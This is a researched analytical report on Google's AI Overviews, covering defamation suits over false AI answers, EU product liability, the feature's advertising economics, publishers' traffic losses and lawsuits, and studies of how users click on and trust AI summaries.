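In the United States, defamation plaintiffs usually have to show that the publisher was at fault, not just that the statement was false. An ordinary person or company normally has to prove carelessness, and a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. These tests are hard to meet for an AI answer because they concern a human state of mind, and no employee reads the answer before it appears.

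Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, but whether it covers text from a company's own model is unsettled. The judges in Munich faced a similar question and decided that the text was Google's. Free speech is the other open issue. An opinion article in Live Science notes that OpenAI has claimed constitutional protection for ChatGPT's output, and recommends the German reasoning as a template for a future American ruling.

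Three cases have come closest to an answer:

- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. His complaint is about false accusations from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, and from Gemma, a model for developers. It does not concern AI Overviews. In July 2026 a judge in Delaware refused to dismiss the case.
- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. An Overview had reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and no such lawsuit existed. PPC Land names the underlying model, Gemini, as the source.
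- Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false account in which he stood accused of embezzlement. A trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer did not believe it and because ChatGPT came with warnings about mistakes.

The Delaware decision does little more than let the Starbuck case proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would amount to a valid claim, so Google can still win on the facts. Even a final victory for Starbuck would concern a chatbot that people choose to consult, not an answer that appears above ordinary search results.

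Wolf River's case is the more important one for Overviews, but it seems to have had no final judgment. Its facts resemble those in Munich, where a company also found its name linked to a legal or moral scandal that no source had reported. The Georgia ruling is final but of limited use as a guide. It comes from one trial court, so other courts need not follow it, and it depended on a single reader who doubted what he read. A customer who looks up a solar company and sees a lawsuit mentioned has no particular reason to doubt it.

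Defamation is also mostly a matter of state law, so a judgment in Minnesota would not bind a court in Delaware. A settlement would bind only the parties. Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta ended in a settlement in 2025. Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the first final ruling on an Overview could be a long way off and might come from an unusually weak claim.

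Canada lost its most promising test case in August 2026. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, had sued Google over an Overview that described him as a sex offender, apparently because the software had confused him with another man. The harm was unusually clear, because in December 2025 a concert organiser cancelled his performance and gave the false information as the reason. The suit ended only eight months after the cancellation, which is hardly enough time for a trial.

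### When software counts as a product

All these cases treat an Overview as a statement. Product-liability law would instead treat the software behind it as a product that can be defective. An injured person would then have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

For decades it was unclear whether product liability law in the European Union applied to software. Directive 2024/2853 removes that doubt for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 by listing software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. The directive covers products that a company supplies in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so Google would have difficulty arguing that Search is exempt because users don't pay for it.

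The directive covers only death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. It also does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses such as cancelled orders, so the Munich publishers, Wolf River Electric and MacIsaac would get nothing from it. Someone who became ill after receiving wrong advice about a medicine would at least have suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers.

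That person would face a second obstacle because, according to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's highest court had reached a similar conclusion about newspapers in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on.

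Google could argue that an Overview is only advice, like the newspaper column. The patient's lawyer could reply that the newspaper printed an author's mistake, whereas the software itself generates an Overview in response to a question. A program that calculates insulin doses also produces only information, and it would be odd if its maker were not liable for a fatal miscalculation. An Overview falls somewhere between the dose calculator and the newspaper. It answers whatever people type, but the more specific the answer is to one person's symptoms and medicines, the less it resembles a printed health column. A claim looks possible, but the exclusion of information makes it risky.

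There could also be argument over whether the directive applies to Overviews, because Google launched them in Europe before the directive took effect. But Google keeps replacing the model that writes them, and the directive can treat a substantially modified product as new.

If a case got that far, the directive would let courts order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. The patient would still have to show how the Overview was worded at the time, and the wording is likely to have changed before anyone checks.

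## How AI Overviews make money

The judges in Munich treated AI search as a business without asking how it makes money. Overviews are free to read. Advertisers fund Google Search, but Google's parent, Alphabet, does not publish how much of its ad revenue comes from pages with an Overview.

### What an Overview earns and costs

Google auctions the ad space on a results page each time someone searches, and advertisers pay when a user clicks. Revenue from a search therefore depends on how many ads appear, how often people click them and the price of a click. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, points out that many searches show no ads because they have no apparent commercial value. Google earns nothing when someone looks up the date of a battle, but may earn several dollars when someone looks for a divorce lawyer.

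AI Overviews can raise Google's ad income in several ways. People who get quick answers may search more often, and Google can place ads above, below or, in some countries, inside the Overview. Overviews may also keep people from taking their questions to rival chatbots, where Google earns nothing. But a reader who finds the answer in the Overview may leave without clicking an ad, and Google has to pay for the computing that each Overview uses.

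It is hard to tell whether AI Overviews raise Google's profit, as some rough arithmetic shows. Google's revenue from search and related advertising was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the average search brings in at most about 5 cents, or $50 per 1,000 searches. Suppose that Overviews lead people to make 30 more searches for every 1,000 and cost 0.2 cents per search (both figures are invented). Google then takes in $51.50 and spends $2.06 on Overviews, which leaves $49.44, 56 cents less than before. But if, without Overviews, people would have taken 30 of the original 1,000 searches to a chatbot, Google would have earned only $48.50, so Overviews left it 94 cents better off.

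Nobody can count the searches that would have gone elsewhere without AI Overviews. Google could estimate the number by withholding Overviews from a random group of users for several months and comparing their searches and ad clicks with everyone else's. It often tests changes on small groups of users, so it may well have such figures, but it hasn't published them.

The cost of the computing is also unclear. In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google had cut the cost of AI Mode responses to the lowest level since launch, but he gave no figure. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double the year before, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). That spending also covers data centres for Google's cloud customers, whose payments doubled over the same period, so it is a poor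 guide to what an Overview costs.

### Search revenue in 2026

Search revenue grew 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Growth was 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in the second, then fell to 12 percent in the third. Third-quarter revenue was almost the same as second-quarter revenue, which PPC Land put at $63.3 billion.

Paid clicks rose 8 percent and the average price of a click rose 4 percent, which together account for the 12 percent increase (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). These figures come from Alphabet's quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Over the first nine months of the year, the price also rose 4 percent but clicks rose 11 percent, so the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks.

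Pichai said searches were growing faster than at any time in five years, but Alphabet did not give the rate. If searches rose by 15 percent, for example, an 8 percent rise in paid clicks would mean about 6 percent fewer ad clicks per search. The real ratio is uncertain, partly because Alphabet's count of paid clicks includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store. If ad clicks per search did fall, Overviews may have satisfied people who would otherwise have clicked an ad, or the extra searches may be of a kind that never attracted advertisers.

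Landymore (2026) argues in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* that people who get an answer from an Overview no longer scroll to the ads, so fewer users see and click them. The filing shows that total paid clicks rose, though the average search may still lead to fewer. Landymore also cites a New York Times report that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That happened because cloud revenue doubled to $30.71 billion. If cloud revenue had stayed the same as a year earlier, search would have made up almost 57 percent of the total, slightly more than the year before.

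Marshall Evans, a marketer, told the Times that he now spends $500 a month on search ads for a client, down from $2,000, and buys ads on streaming services and Reddit instead. Other advertisers evidently more than replaced his spending, because both the number of clicks and the price per click rose. His account could still be an early sign of trouble for small businesses, which have less money to keep them going while they wait to see what happens.

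### Overviews compared with ordinary results

In 2025, Google repeatedly told investors that AI Overviews earn about as much as ordinary search results. AdExchanger's report on the July 2025 investor call described this statement by Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, as "mantra-like". The same article said Google's AI search features had yet to generate significant revenue. Both can be true if the ads around an Overview earn as much as before, while ads designed for AI answers still earn little.

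Google's claim depends on comparing similar searches with and without Overviews. Overviews appear far more often on questions than on other searches, and questions probably attract fewer ads than product searches, so comparing all pages with an Overview to all pages without one would make Overviews look worse than they are. Google presumably compared similar searches, but Alphabet does not publish the method or the result. By July 2026 the claim was also less exact. PPC Land's account of that quarter's call describes earnings on searches with Overviews as "encouraging", which could describe a rate somewhat below that of ordinary results or one above it.

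Alphabet has been more open about AI Mode, the separate chatbot-like part of Search. On 28 October 2026 Schindler said that searches there earn less than ordinary ones, though he did not say how much less. He gave this as one reason for the slower growth, along with currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company went public in 2004.

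Schindler said this was because many AI Mode searches are what advertisers call "upper funnel", made by people who are still exploring and not yet ready to buy. For example, someone comparing types of heat pump is worth less to an installer today than someone asking for a quote. He added that most AI Mode searches are ones people would not otherwise have made, which would create more chances to earn money over time.

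These two statements are only partly compatible. A search that would not otherwise have happened can lower the average revenue per search, but it can't reduce total revenue. If AI Mode slowed revenue growth, some of its searches must have replaced ordinary ones that earned more. Schindler's word "majority" is consistent with this.

AI Mode's weaker earnings matter for Overviews because Google is joining the two. In December 2025 it began a test that let mobile users move from an Overview straight into AI Mode, and in July 2026 Pichai described them as "one seamless Search experience". An Overview could earn the usual rate on its own page and then send the user to a conversation that earns less. A revenue figure for Overviews alone would leave out that conversation.

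Google has responded by selling more advertising inside AI answers. In AI Mode, a format called Highlighted Answers puts links marked as sponsored into lists that the model writes, and another, Direct Offers, lets shops such as Gap present discounts. Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in the week of the share fall. Rijo therefore sees no sign of a retreat, although one user had reported that the AI Mode button was missing from the search bar.

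Readers can ignore a sponsored block at the top of a page, but an ad inside an answer is harder to separate from the rest. If one of five recommended hotels has paid to be listed, the reader has to notice the label, and may wonder whether payment affected the other four.

### Whose ads appear with an Overview

Xu and colleagues, who studied trending searches in the United States, used the filter rules of ad-blocking software to check for ads on the pages that Overviews cited. They also looked for Google's own sponsored results on the pages where Overviews appeared.

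Of 61,212 cited links, 50.6 percent led to pages with display advertising. That figure is too low because the researchers did not visit social media and video sites and counted them as having no ads. Without those links, the share was 59 percent overall, about 68 percent for sports and 31 percent for health. Health publishers may still have something to lose, because sites that sell subscriptions or services also need visitors.

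Google's own ads appeared on 164 of the 7,583 results pages with an Overview, or 2.2 percent. At least one ad stood above the Overview on 39 pages, or 0.5 percent, and no ads appeared inside an Overview.

These percentages almost certainly understate how often ads accompany Overviews in ordinary use, because the sample came from trending searches, which reflect sudden surges of interest in events such as a match or a celebrity's death. People look for car insurance or a plumber at a steady rate, so those searches seldom trend, however much advertisers pay for them. Sport made up 51 percent of the sample and entertainment 15 percent, while shopping made up only 158 of the 55,393 searches. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Their browser also started each search with no history, which may have affected the ads Google showed.

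Xu and colleagues conclude that Overviews add to Google's advertising space without replacing any of it, since the ads and the Overview occupy different parts of the page. Their data don't establish this, because they looked for Google's ads only on pages with an Overview and so can't tell whether the same searches would have carried more ads without one. They also didn't measure clicks, and a reader who stops at the Overview skips the ads below it as well as the links.

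Their comparison between Google and the publishers is sounder. A publisher earns from display ads only if somebody opens the page. Google has already shown its own ads by the time the reader sees the Overview, and the reader may still click on one.

### The publishers' complaint

For most of Google's history, publishers let it copy their pages into its index, and Google sent them visitors in return. Publishers now object that Google uses the same copies to produce summaries that make those visits unnecessary. A recipe site, for instance, pays a cook and a photographer, and Google uses their work to answer the reader's question on its own results page.

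There is good evidence that traffic has fallen, though some of the most striking examples are the weakest. Xu and colleagues collect several:

| Who | Reported loss | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stereogum, a music site | 70% of advertising revenue | The publisher's own explanation |
| The Planet D, a travel blog | 90% of traffic; the blog closed | One site, before and after Overviews |
| Members of Digital Content Next, a trade association | Median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 | Survey, compared with the year before |
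| English Wikipedia | About 15% of traffic to articles | Statistical study designed to isolate the effect of Overviews |

A site that loses 90 percent of its visitors may also have dropped in Google's ordinary ranking or lost readers to social media. The survey covers many publishers, but other things also changed between the two years it compares, and some members gained traffic, though twice as many lost it. The Wikipedia study is the most informative because it tries to rule out such causes. A randomised experiment also found a loss of traffic, with Overviews reducing clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent.

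Google also sells ads on other people's websites and apps and shares the income with the owners. In the third quarter of 2026, people saw 14 percent fewer of these ads than a year earlier, and Google described AdSense, the part of this business that serves websites, as shrinking in its filing. Fewer visits to those sites could explain the fall, but so could publishers moving to other advertising firms or pages carrying fewer ads at higher prices. The price per thousand views rose 14 percent, which fits the last explanation.

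Google replies that its AI features send people to the web. In July 2026 Pichai put the number at "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google handles almost 100 billion searches a week, so five billion clicks, for example, would be about one for every twenty searches, though only some searches involve an AI answer. More importantly, Pichai did not say how many clicks websites would have received without the AI features, which is what the publishers dispute.

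Google also argues that people now search more. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, Google said on its October 2025 call that the effect of Overviews on the number of searches had become "even stronger", and that commercial searches were growing too. Even if this is true, publishers could be worse off. For example, if Overviews raised the number of searches by 10 percent but cut clicks per search by 38 percent, websites would lose almost a third of their visits.

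Xu and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which publishers who lose income produce less, Overviews rely more on posts by ordinary users, and the Overviews' claims become less well supported. The first two steps are plausible, but the third is doubtful given their own finding that the credibility of a cited page had little to do with whether it supported the Overview. Readers would be more likely to lose out because there would be less reporting for Overviews to summarise.

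### The Chegg and Penske suits

Chegg, an American company that sells study help online, sued Google under competition law in 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, later sued too. Both said Overviews had reduced their traffic and revenue. They argued that Google had effectively forced them to supply material for Overviews, because the only way to avoid it was to give up their place in Search.

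On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, dismissed both suits. He found that the companies had shown only that they expected Google to send them visitors if they made their content available free of charge. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, adding that this is how a general search engine works (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

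The publishers' claim failed without an agreement because they were complaining about the terms of a trade, in which Google sent them visitors only if they also supplied content for its summaries. The judge saw no trade whose terms Google could have abused, only a search engine that reads open pages and publishers who hoped to benefit. This may be right as a matter of law, but it describes the publishers' position less well, since a news site that disappears from Google loses readers it can't easily find elsewhere. Judge Mehta seems to have recognised this, writing that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that their problem might lie beyond competition law and be better suited to Congress or regulators.

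This reasoning does not depend on whether Overviews are a separate product from Search, though the outcome of another case could. A dominant firm can break competition law by forcing customers who want one product to take another, but only if the two are separate products. Google treats Overviews as part of Search, which supports the view that there is only one product. Publishers could answer that Google asks them for two different things, a page to link to and a page to rewrite, and that many of them would gladly supply the first without the second.

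Two local newspaper companies, the owners of the Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had lost similar cases in March. After the September ruling, The Information, a technology news site, observed that American publishers have few options left besides licensing deals. They would negotiate from a weak position, because Google can already use their pages without paying.

### Regulators and the opt-out

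European regulators can act against a dominant firm without proving that it made an agreement with another firm, because EU and British law also cover what a dominant firm does alone. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI answers on unfair terms. Such investigations have no legal deadline and often take years.

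Britain has moved faster under a newer law. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for Google without first proving that the company broke the law. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of Overviews while remaining in Search.

Publishers did not have that choice at the time of the Washington University study, in March and April 2026. They could use the instruction "noindex", which removes a page from Google, or "nosnippet", which also deletes the excerpt under its ordinary link. Either would reduce their visitors. The setting that Google introduced that summer, after pressure from the British authority, separates the two uses for the first time.

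Opting out of AI Overviews may help publishers less than they hope. An Overview cites eight pages on average, and if one publisher withdraws, the model can usually get the same facts from another. The publisher would then have no link in the Overview, and readers would still have no need to visit its site. Opting out makes sense for material that nobody else has, such as an exclusive investigation, at least until other sites repeat it. For anything else, publishers would have to withdraw together for it to work, and an agreement among competitors to do so could break competition law.

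Fines alone are unlikely to change Google's behaviour. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid one of the largest competition fines in history, $5.2 billion, in an older European case about its Android phone software. That was about a week's search revenue. A rule requiring Google to pay for the pages it summarises, or to make the links in an Overview more prominent, would affect the business every day.

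### Did rivals hurry Google?

Many critics believe that Google released Overviews before they were ready because it feared competition from chatbots. The timing is consistent with this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Three months later, Google began an opt-in experiment with AI answers in Search.

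A court finding supports part of this. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled, in a case brought by the American government, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also found that Google had sped up the launch of Bard in response to Microsoft, and treated this as perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. The finding concerns Bard, which people had to seek out, and doesn't show that Google also sped up the launch of Overviews.

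The best argument that Google didn't rush AI Overviews is that it tested them for a year. It could have shown AI answers to everyone in May 2023, when interest in ChatGPT was at its height. The launch in May 2024 came one day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, but Google had set the date of its conference well in advance. However, Google went from an opt-in test to hundreds of millions of users within about a week, and then needed more than a dozen changes by the end of the month. If it had released the feature to 1 percent of users and then 5, far fewer people would probably have seen the answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks.

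The same 2024 ruling supports a different explanation. Judge Mehta found that Google could change its search engine without worrying that users would leave, and saw this as a sign of monopoly power. A company in that position can release an unfinished feature with little risk of losing users. Google may have wanted AI answers in Search because of pressure from chatbots, and the lack of pressure from other search engines may have let it release them despite public errors.

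Google's later conduct suggests that the fear of chatbots was real. It has kept expanding AI Mode even though those searches earn less, which makes more sense if it would otherwise lose them to competitors. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the New York Times that Google was turning "the best business in the world for 10 years" into one without the same advantages.

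## What users do with the summaries and how far they trust them

Google counts more than two billion monthly users of AI Overviews, but that number includes everyone shown one on a results page, whether or not they wanted or believed it.

Suppose a woman looks up a museum's closing time. She reads the Overview because it is at the top of the page, and sets off without opening the museum's website. That evening she tells a pollster that she doesn't much trust AI summaries. She can rely on the Overview without trusting it because a wrong closing time would cost her only a bus fare.

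Researchers measure use with Google's user numbers and with surveys that ask people whether they read AI summaries. They measure reliance with records of what people click, but only roughly, since someone who opens no link may have given up or already known the answer. Survey questions about trust measure opinions, which people may not act on.

### What people click

The best-known click figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, all survey panel members who had agreed to install tracking software. It ran their 68,879 different Google searches again in April and found that 18 percent produced an Overview.

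People clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a link inside the Overview on only 1 percent. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an Overview and 16 percent of pages without, although Pew counted a session as over once somebody had left the browser for five seconds. These figures support the Munich judges' assumption that many readers go no further than the Overview.

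The comparison is not quite fair, because Overviews appear mostly on questions, and a question may need only a one-line answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that accounted for each person's habits, the length of the search and whether it was a question. On short keyword searches, the odds of a click were still only about half as high when an Overview appeared. The difference in how often people ended their session with and without an Overview was much smaller for questions, because people who asked a question were more likely to end their session even without one.

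Pew ran the searches weeks after the panel did, so some pages in its "with Overview" group may not have had an Overview in March, and some in the other group may have had one. Random errors of this kind make the groups look more alike, so the real gap may be larger. But the researchers say their data, which are observational, cannot show cause.

### An experiment with hidden Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of Overviews by hiding them from some people. They wrote a Chrome extension and recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history for the previous 20 days had to include at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 active days, which excluded people who used the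 computer mainly to fill in surveys. The 1,065 people who qualified in January 2026 had an average age of about 38, and about 42 percent were men.

The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. One group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 had to use AI Mode for every search.

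Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of the searches in the first two groups. The extension recorded when it had hidden one, so Agarwal and Sen could compare like with like:

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for which Google produced an Overview** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary links, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
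| **Searches for which it produced none** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary links, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38 percent and raised the share of zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 33 percent. When a search produced no Overview for the extension to hide, the two groups behaved almost alike, so the extension probably affected behavior only by hiding Overviews. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revised the figures slightly, to 39.8 and 34.5 percent. They also report that links inside Overviews supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks. People who opened a website stayed there equally long with and without Overviews, although Google has claimed that Overviews send websites better visitors.

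The table also allows an estimate of how often people rely on an Overview in place of a website. Of 100 searches with an Overview, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and 28 end with a click in spite of it. In the other 18, the Overview replaces a visit to a website. (This assumes that an Overview never prompts a click that would not otherwise have happened.)

UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website. Many of those would have ended that way without an AI Overview, so the total number of zero-click searches is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI.

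### Why nobody missed them

At the end of the two weeks, after being paid, participants rated Google Search about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. The ratings were the same with and without Overviews. In both groups, more than 95 percent had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visits away from websites without measurably improving people's experience. Their study is the best available evidence against Google's statement that people who use Overviews are more satisfied, since Google's comparison may simply reflect who uses them. It is weaker evidence that Overviews are worthless, because participants rated Google as a whole and more than half of their searches would have had no Overview in either group. People may also welcome an answer that saves them twenty seconds without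 raising their rating from 4 to 5. The sample was smaller than the roughly 1,500 people Agarwal and Sen planned for when they registered the study, and it covered only searches on desktop computers.

Google argues that Overviews lead people to search more. In the experiment, people with Overviews made 98 searches on average, about five more than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the estimate is too imprecise to contradict Google, since it is compatible with both no effect and an increase of 10 or even 20 percent.

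People whom the extension sent to AI Mode were much less satisfied. They rated Google about 3 out of 5 and left the study at a higher rate, and some installed other extensions that force Google to show plain links. The true average was probably lower, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had presumably left before the survey. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out. The test also put AI Mode at a disadvantage, because people who only want to reach a particular website have no use for a conversation.

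### What people say about trust

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025, and 65 percent said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Among those who had ever come across one, 6 percent said they trusted the information in these summaries a lot, 48 percent some, 34 percent not too much and 12 percent not at all. Of the same group, 20 percent found them extremely or very useful, 52 percent somewhat useful, and the rest not too useful or not at all useful.

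Roughly half of the people in this survey therefore gave a middling answer to each question, and "some" trust is hard to interpret. It could describe someone who believes an Overview about a film's running time but opens a hospital's page about a medicine, which would be sensible, or someone who believes everything but doesn't like to admit it. The question also covers every search engine, so it measures trust in AI search summaries generally, not just Google's. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 63 percent of people with high incomes had at least some trust, compared with 50 percent of people with low incomes, and that Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

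In a May 2025 Morning Consult survey, 10 percent of American adults said they "always only" refer to the AI summary when they search, and 18 percent said they usually do but sometimes scroll further. By their own account, more than a quarter rely mainly on the summary. Another 31 percent said they use the summary and the ordinary results equally often.

Such accounts are not very exact. In Verasight's *What people want from AI search summaries*, a survey from the summer of 2025, 44 percent of adults thought they had seen an AI summary on every or almost every search in the past week. In Pew's browsing records from March 2025, only 18 percent of searches had one, and even in January 2026 Agarwal and Sen found them on only 42 percent. Google showed more Overviews as 2025 went on, but probably not on nearly every search for almost half of the population. People may remember only the searches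 that had one.

### Links raise trust, even random ones

Links are supposed to help readers check an answer, but they also make the answer look more reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, separated the two effects. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website that passed them to ChatGPT and shortened the answers to at most three sentences. Some participants saw no links, some saw one and some saw five. Part of the group saw random links that had turned up for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

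Answers with links got higher trust ratings than answers without, and one link raised trust as much as five. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Even the relevant links were not the sources of the answers, because the software found them through a Google search after ChatGPT had written the answers. Readers who take an Overview's links as a sign of quality may be making the same mistake, since in the Northwestern audit of health answers the linked pages supported only about 57 percent of the cited statements.

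Participants checked the links for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10 percent, and even hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Those who checked gave lower ratings. The paper's summary describes this as a decrease in trust when people check, but the data don't establish which came first. People may check the links because they already doubt an answer, or they may come to doubt it because a link leads to an irrelevant page.

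Ding and colleagues borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust somebody is to stop monitoring them, as when a car owner leaves a mechanic to do the repair. On this definition, leaving a link unopened is a sign of trust. The definition fits the car owner better than the museum visitor, who didn't check because a mistake would have mattered so little to her. Whether people check more when more is at stake would be a better measure of trust than how often they check overall.

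### Summaries can change opinions

A summary can also influence people who have no particular opinion about AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) is by a different team from the one that studied trending searches. In April 2025, the team showed 2,004 American adults an imitation results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a subject contained the same twelve results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

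Four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words. A language model wrote it from the same twelve results and was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore changed the emphasis but added no information.

Participants then rated the subject on scales from 1 to 6, such as harmful to beneficial. The average was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 after a summary of the benefits and 3.05 after a summary of the harms. These shifts are modest, about a quarter of the normal spread in people's answers. Taken together, the summaries also changed people's intentions and their support for related policies, but separately, only the summaries of harms had a clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

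People with more general trust in AI were easier to persuade on several of the measures, and summaries of benefits worked best on people who knew little about the subject. But about one participant in five gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. In their study of trending searches, Xu and colleagues suspected that many people don't realise a machine wrote the Overview they are reading. Any distrust these readers have of AI can't affect how they judge the Overview.

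The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary Overview changes opinions. The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, did not let participants open the links, and asked for opinions immediately, so it is unclear how long the shifts lasted. The closest real equivalent may be the Overviews on debate questions that begin with a plain yes or no, which Grossman and colleagues found in about a third of cases.

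It is also uncertain whether seeing Overviews changes how much people trust AI. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at 3.2 or 3.3 out of 5 at the end, whether they had seen Overviews, no Overviews or only AI Mode. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, and most participants had presumably already been seeing Overviews for more than a year.

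### Does continued use show trust?

Google's executives treat heavy use of AI Overviews as a sign that people like and trust them. Critics reply that people use whatever is at the top of the page. The evidence supports the critics on most points, but not all.

In the field experiment, Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the very top of the page, as more than 80 percent were. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times per search with the Overview and 0.60 times without it. For Overviews lower on the page, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. People who sought out Overviews because they trusted them would presumably scroll a little way to find one. But Google chose the positions, so the lower Overviews may have appeared on searches where people wanted a website anyway.

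The experiment also tested whether people who trust AI more rely more on Overviews. Before it began, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. Hiding the Overviews raised clicks to websites by 0.19 per search among those who answered 3 or lower, and by 0.27 among those who answered 4 or 5. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. People with little or moderate trust in AI therefore also let Overviews replace some website visits.

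Differences between age groups are another reason to doubt that people's reliance on the summaries matches their opinion of them. The drop in clicks was larger among participants over 37 than among younger ones. In Pew's survey, however, only 12 percent of people aged 65 and over found AI summaries extremely or very useful, compared with 25 percent of those under 30. The age groups don't match exactly, but older people seem to rely on Overviews at least as much as younger people while thinking less of them.

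Many people, however, seek out machine-written answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. Searching for information was the most common purpose. The drop in clicks in the field experiment was also nearly twice as large among people who were comfortable with AI tools as among the rest, which suggests that some users find the Overview a good substitute for a website.

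In the same survey, 60 percent of adults read AI summaries in search results, 30 percent did not and 10 percent weren't sure. Only about a quarter used the Gemini chatbot, which people have to open themselves. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT is far more popular than Gemini and someone with a quick question has little reason to open a separate app. Still, the gap suggests that a large group reads Google's AI answers only because Google shows them by default.

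When pollsters offer people a choice, opinion divides. Verasight asked 1,509 adults, "If Google let you turn AI summaries off, would you…", followed by a list of options:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep them on for all searches | 25% |
| Turn them off for some searches | 28% |
| Turn them off for all searches | 22% |
| Not sure | 25% |

A few months earlier, the polling company YouGov found that only 21 percent of American adults thought search engines should present results as AI summaries by default, though 51 percent of young men in cities did. Both surveys date from 2025, so opinions may have changed, and both are about a hypothetical setting. Many of the people who told Verasight they would turn the summaries off would never do so.

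The most likely explanation is that most people read Overviews because they are there and believe them when little depends on the answer, while a minority would seek them out. If so, continued use is poor evidence of trust, but it isn't evidence of distrust either.

### What would settle it

An off switch would not be enough to show whether users approve of AI Overviews. If Google added one and 90 percent of users left Overviews on, Google could present that as approval, although many of those users would not know about the switch. If Google instead turned Overviews off by default and few users turned them on, that would prove just as little.

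In a better test, Google would leave Overviews on for one random group, turn them off for another, and make a third choose before its next search, giving everyone the same short explanation. If 90 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second ended up with Overviews, the default would explain most of the use. If the figures were 70 and 60, most users would have a real preference. The third group would show how many people want Overviews when neither choice is easier.

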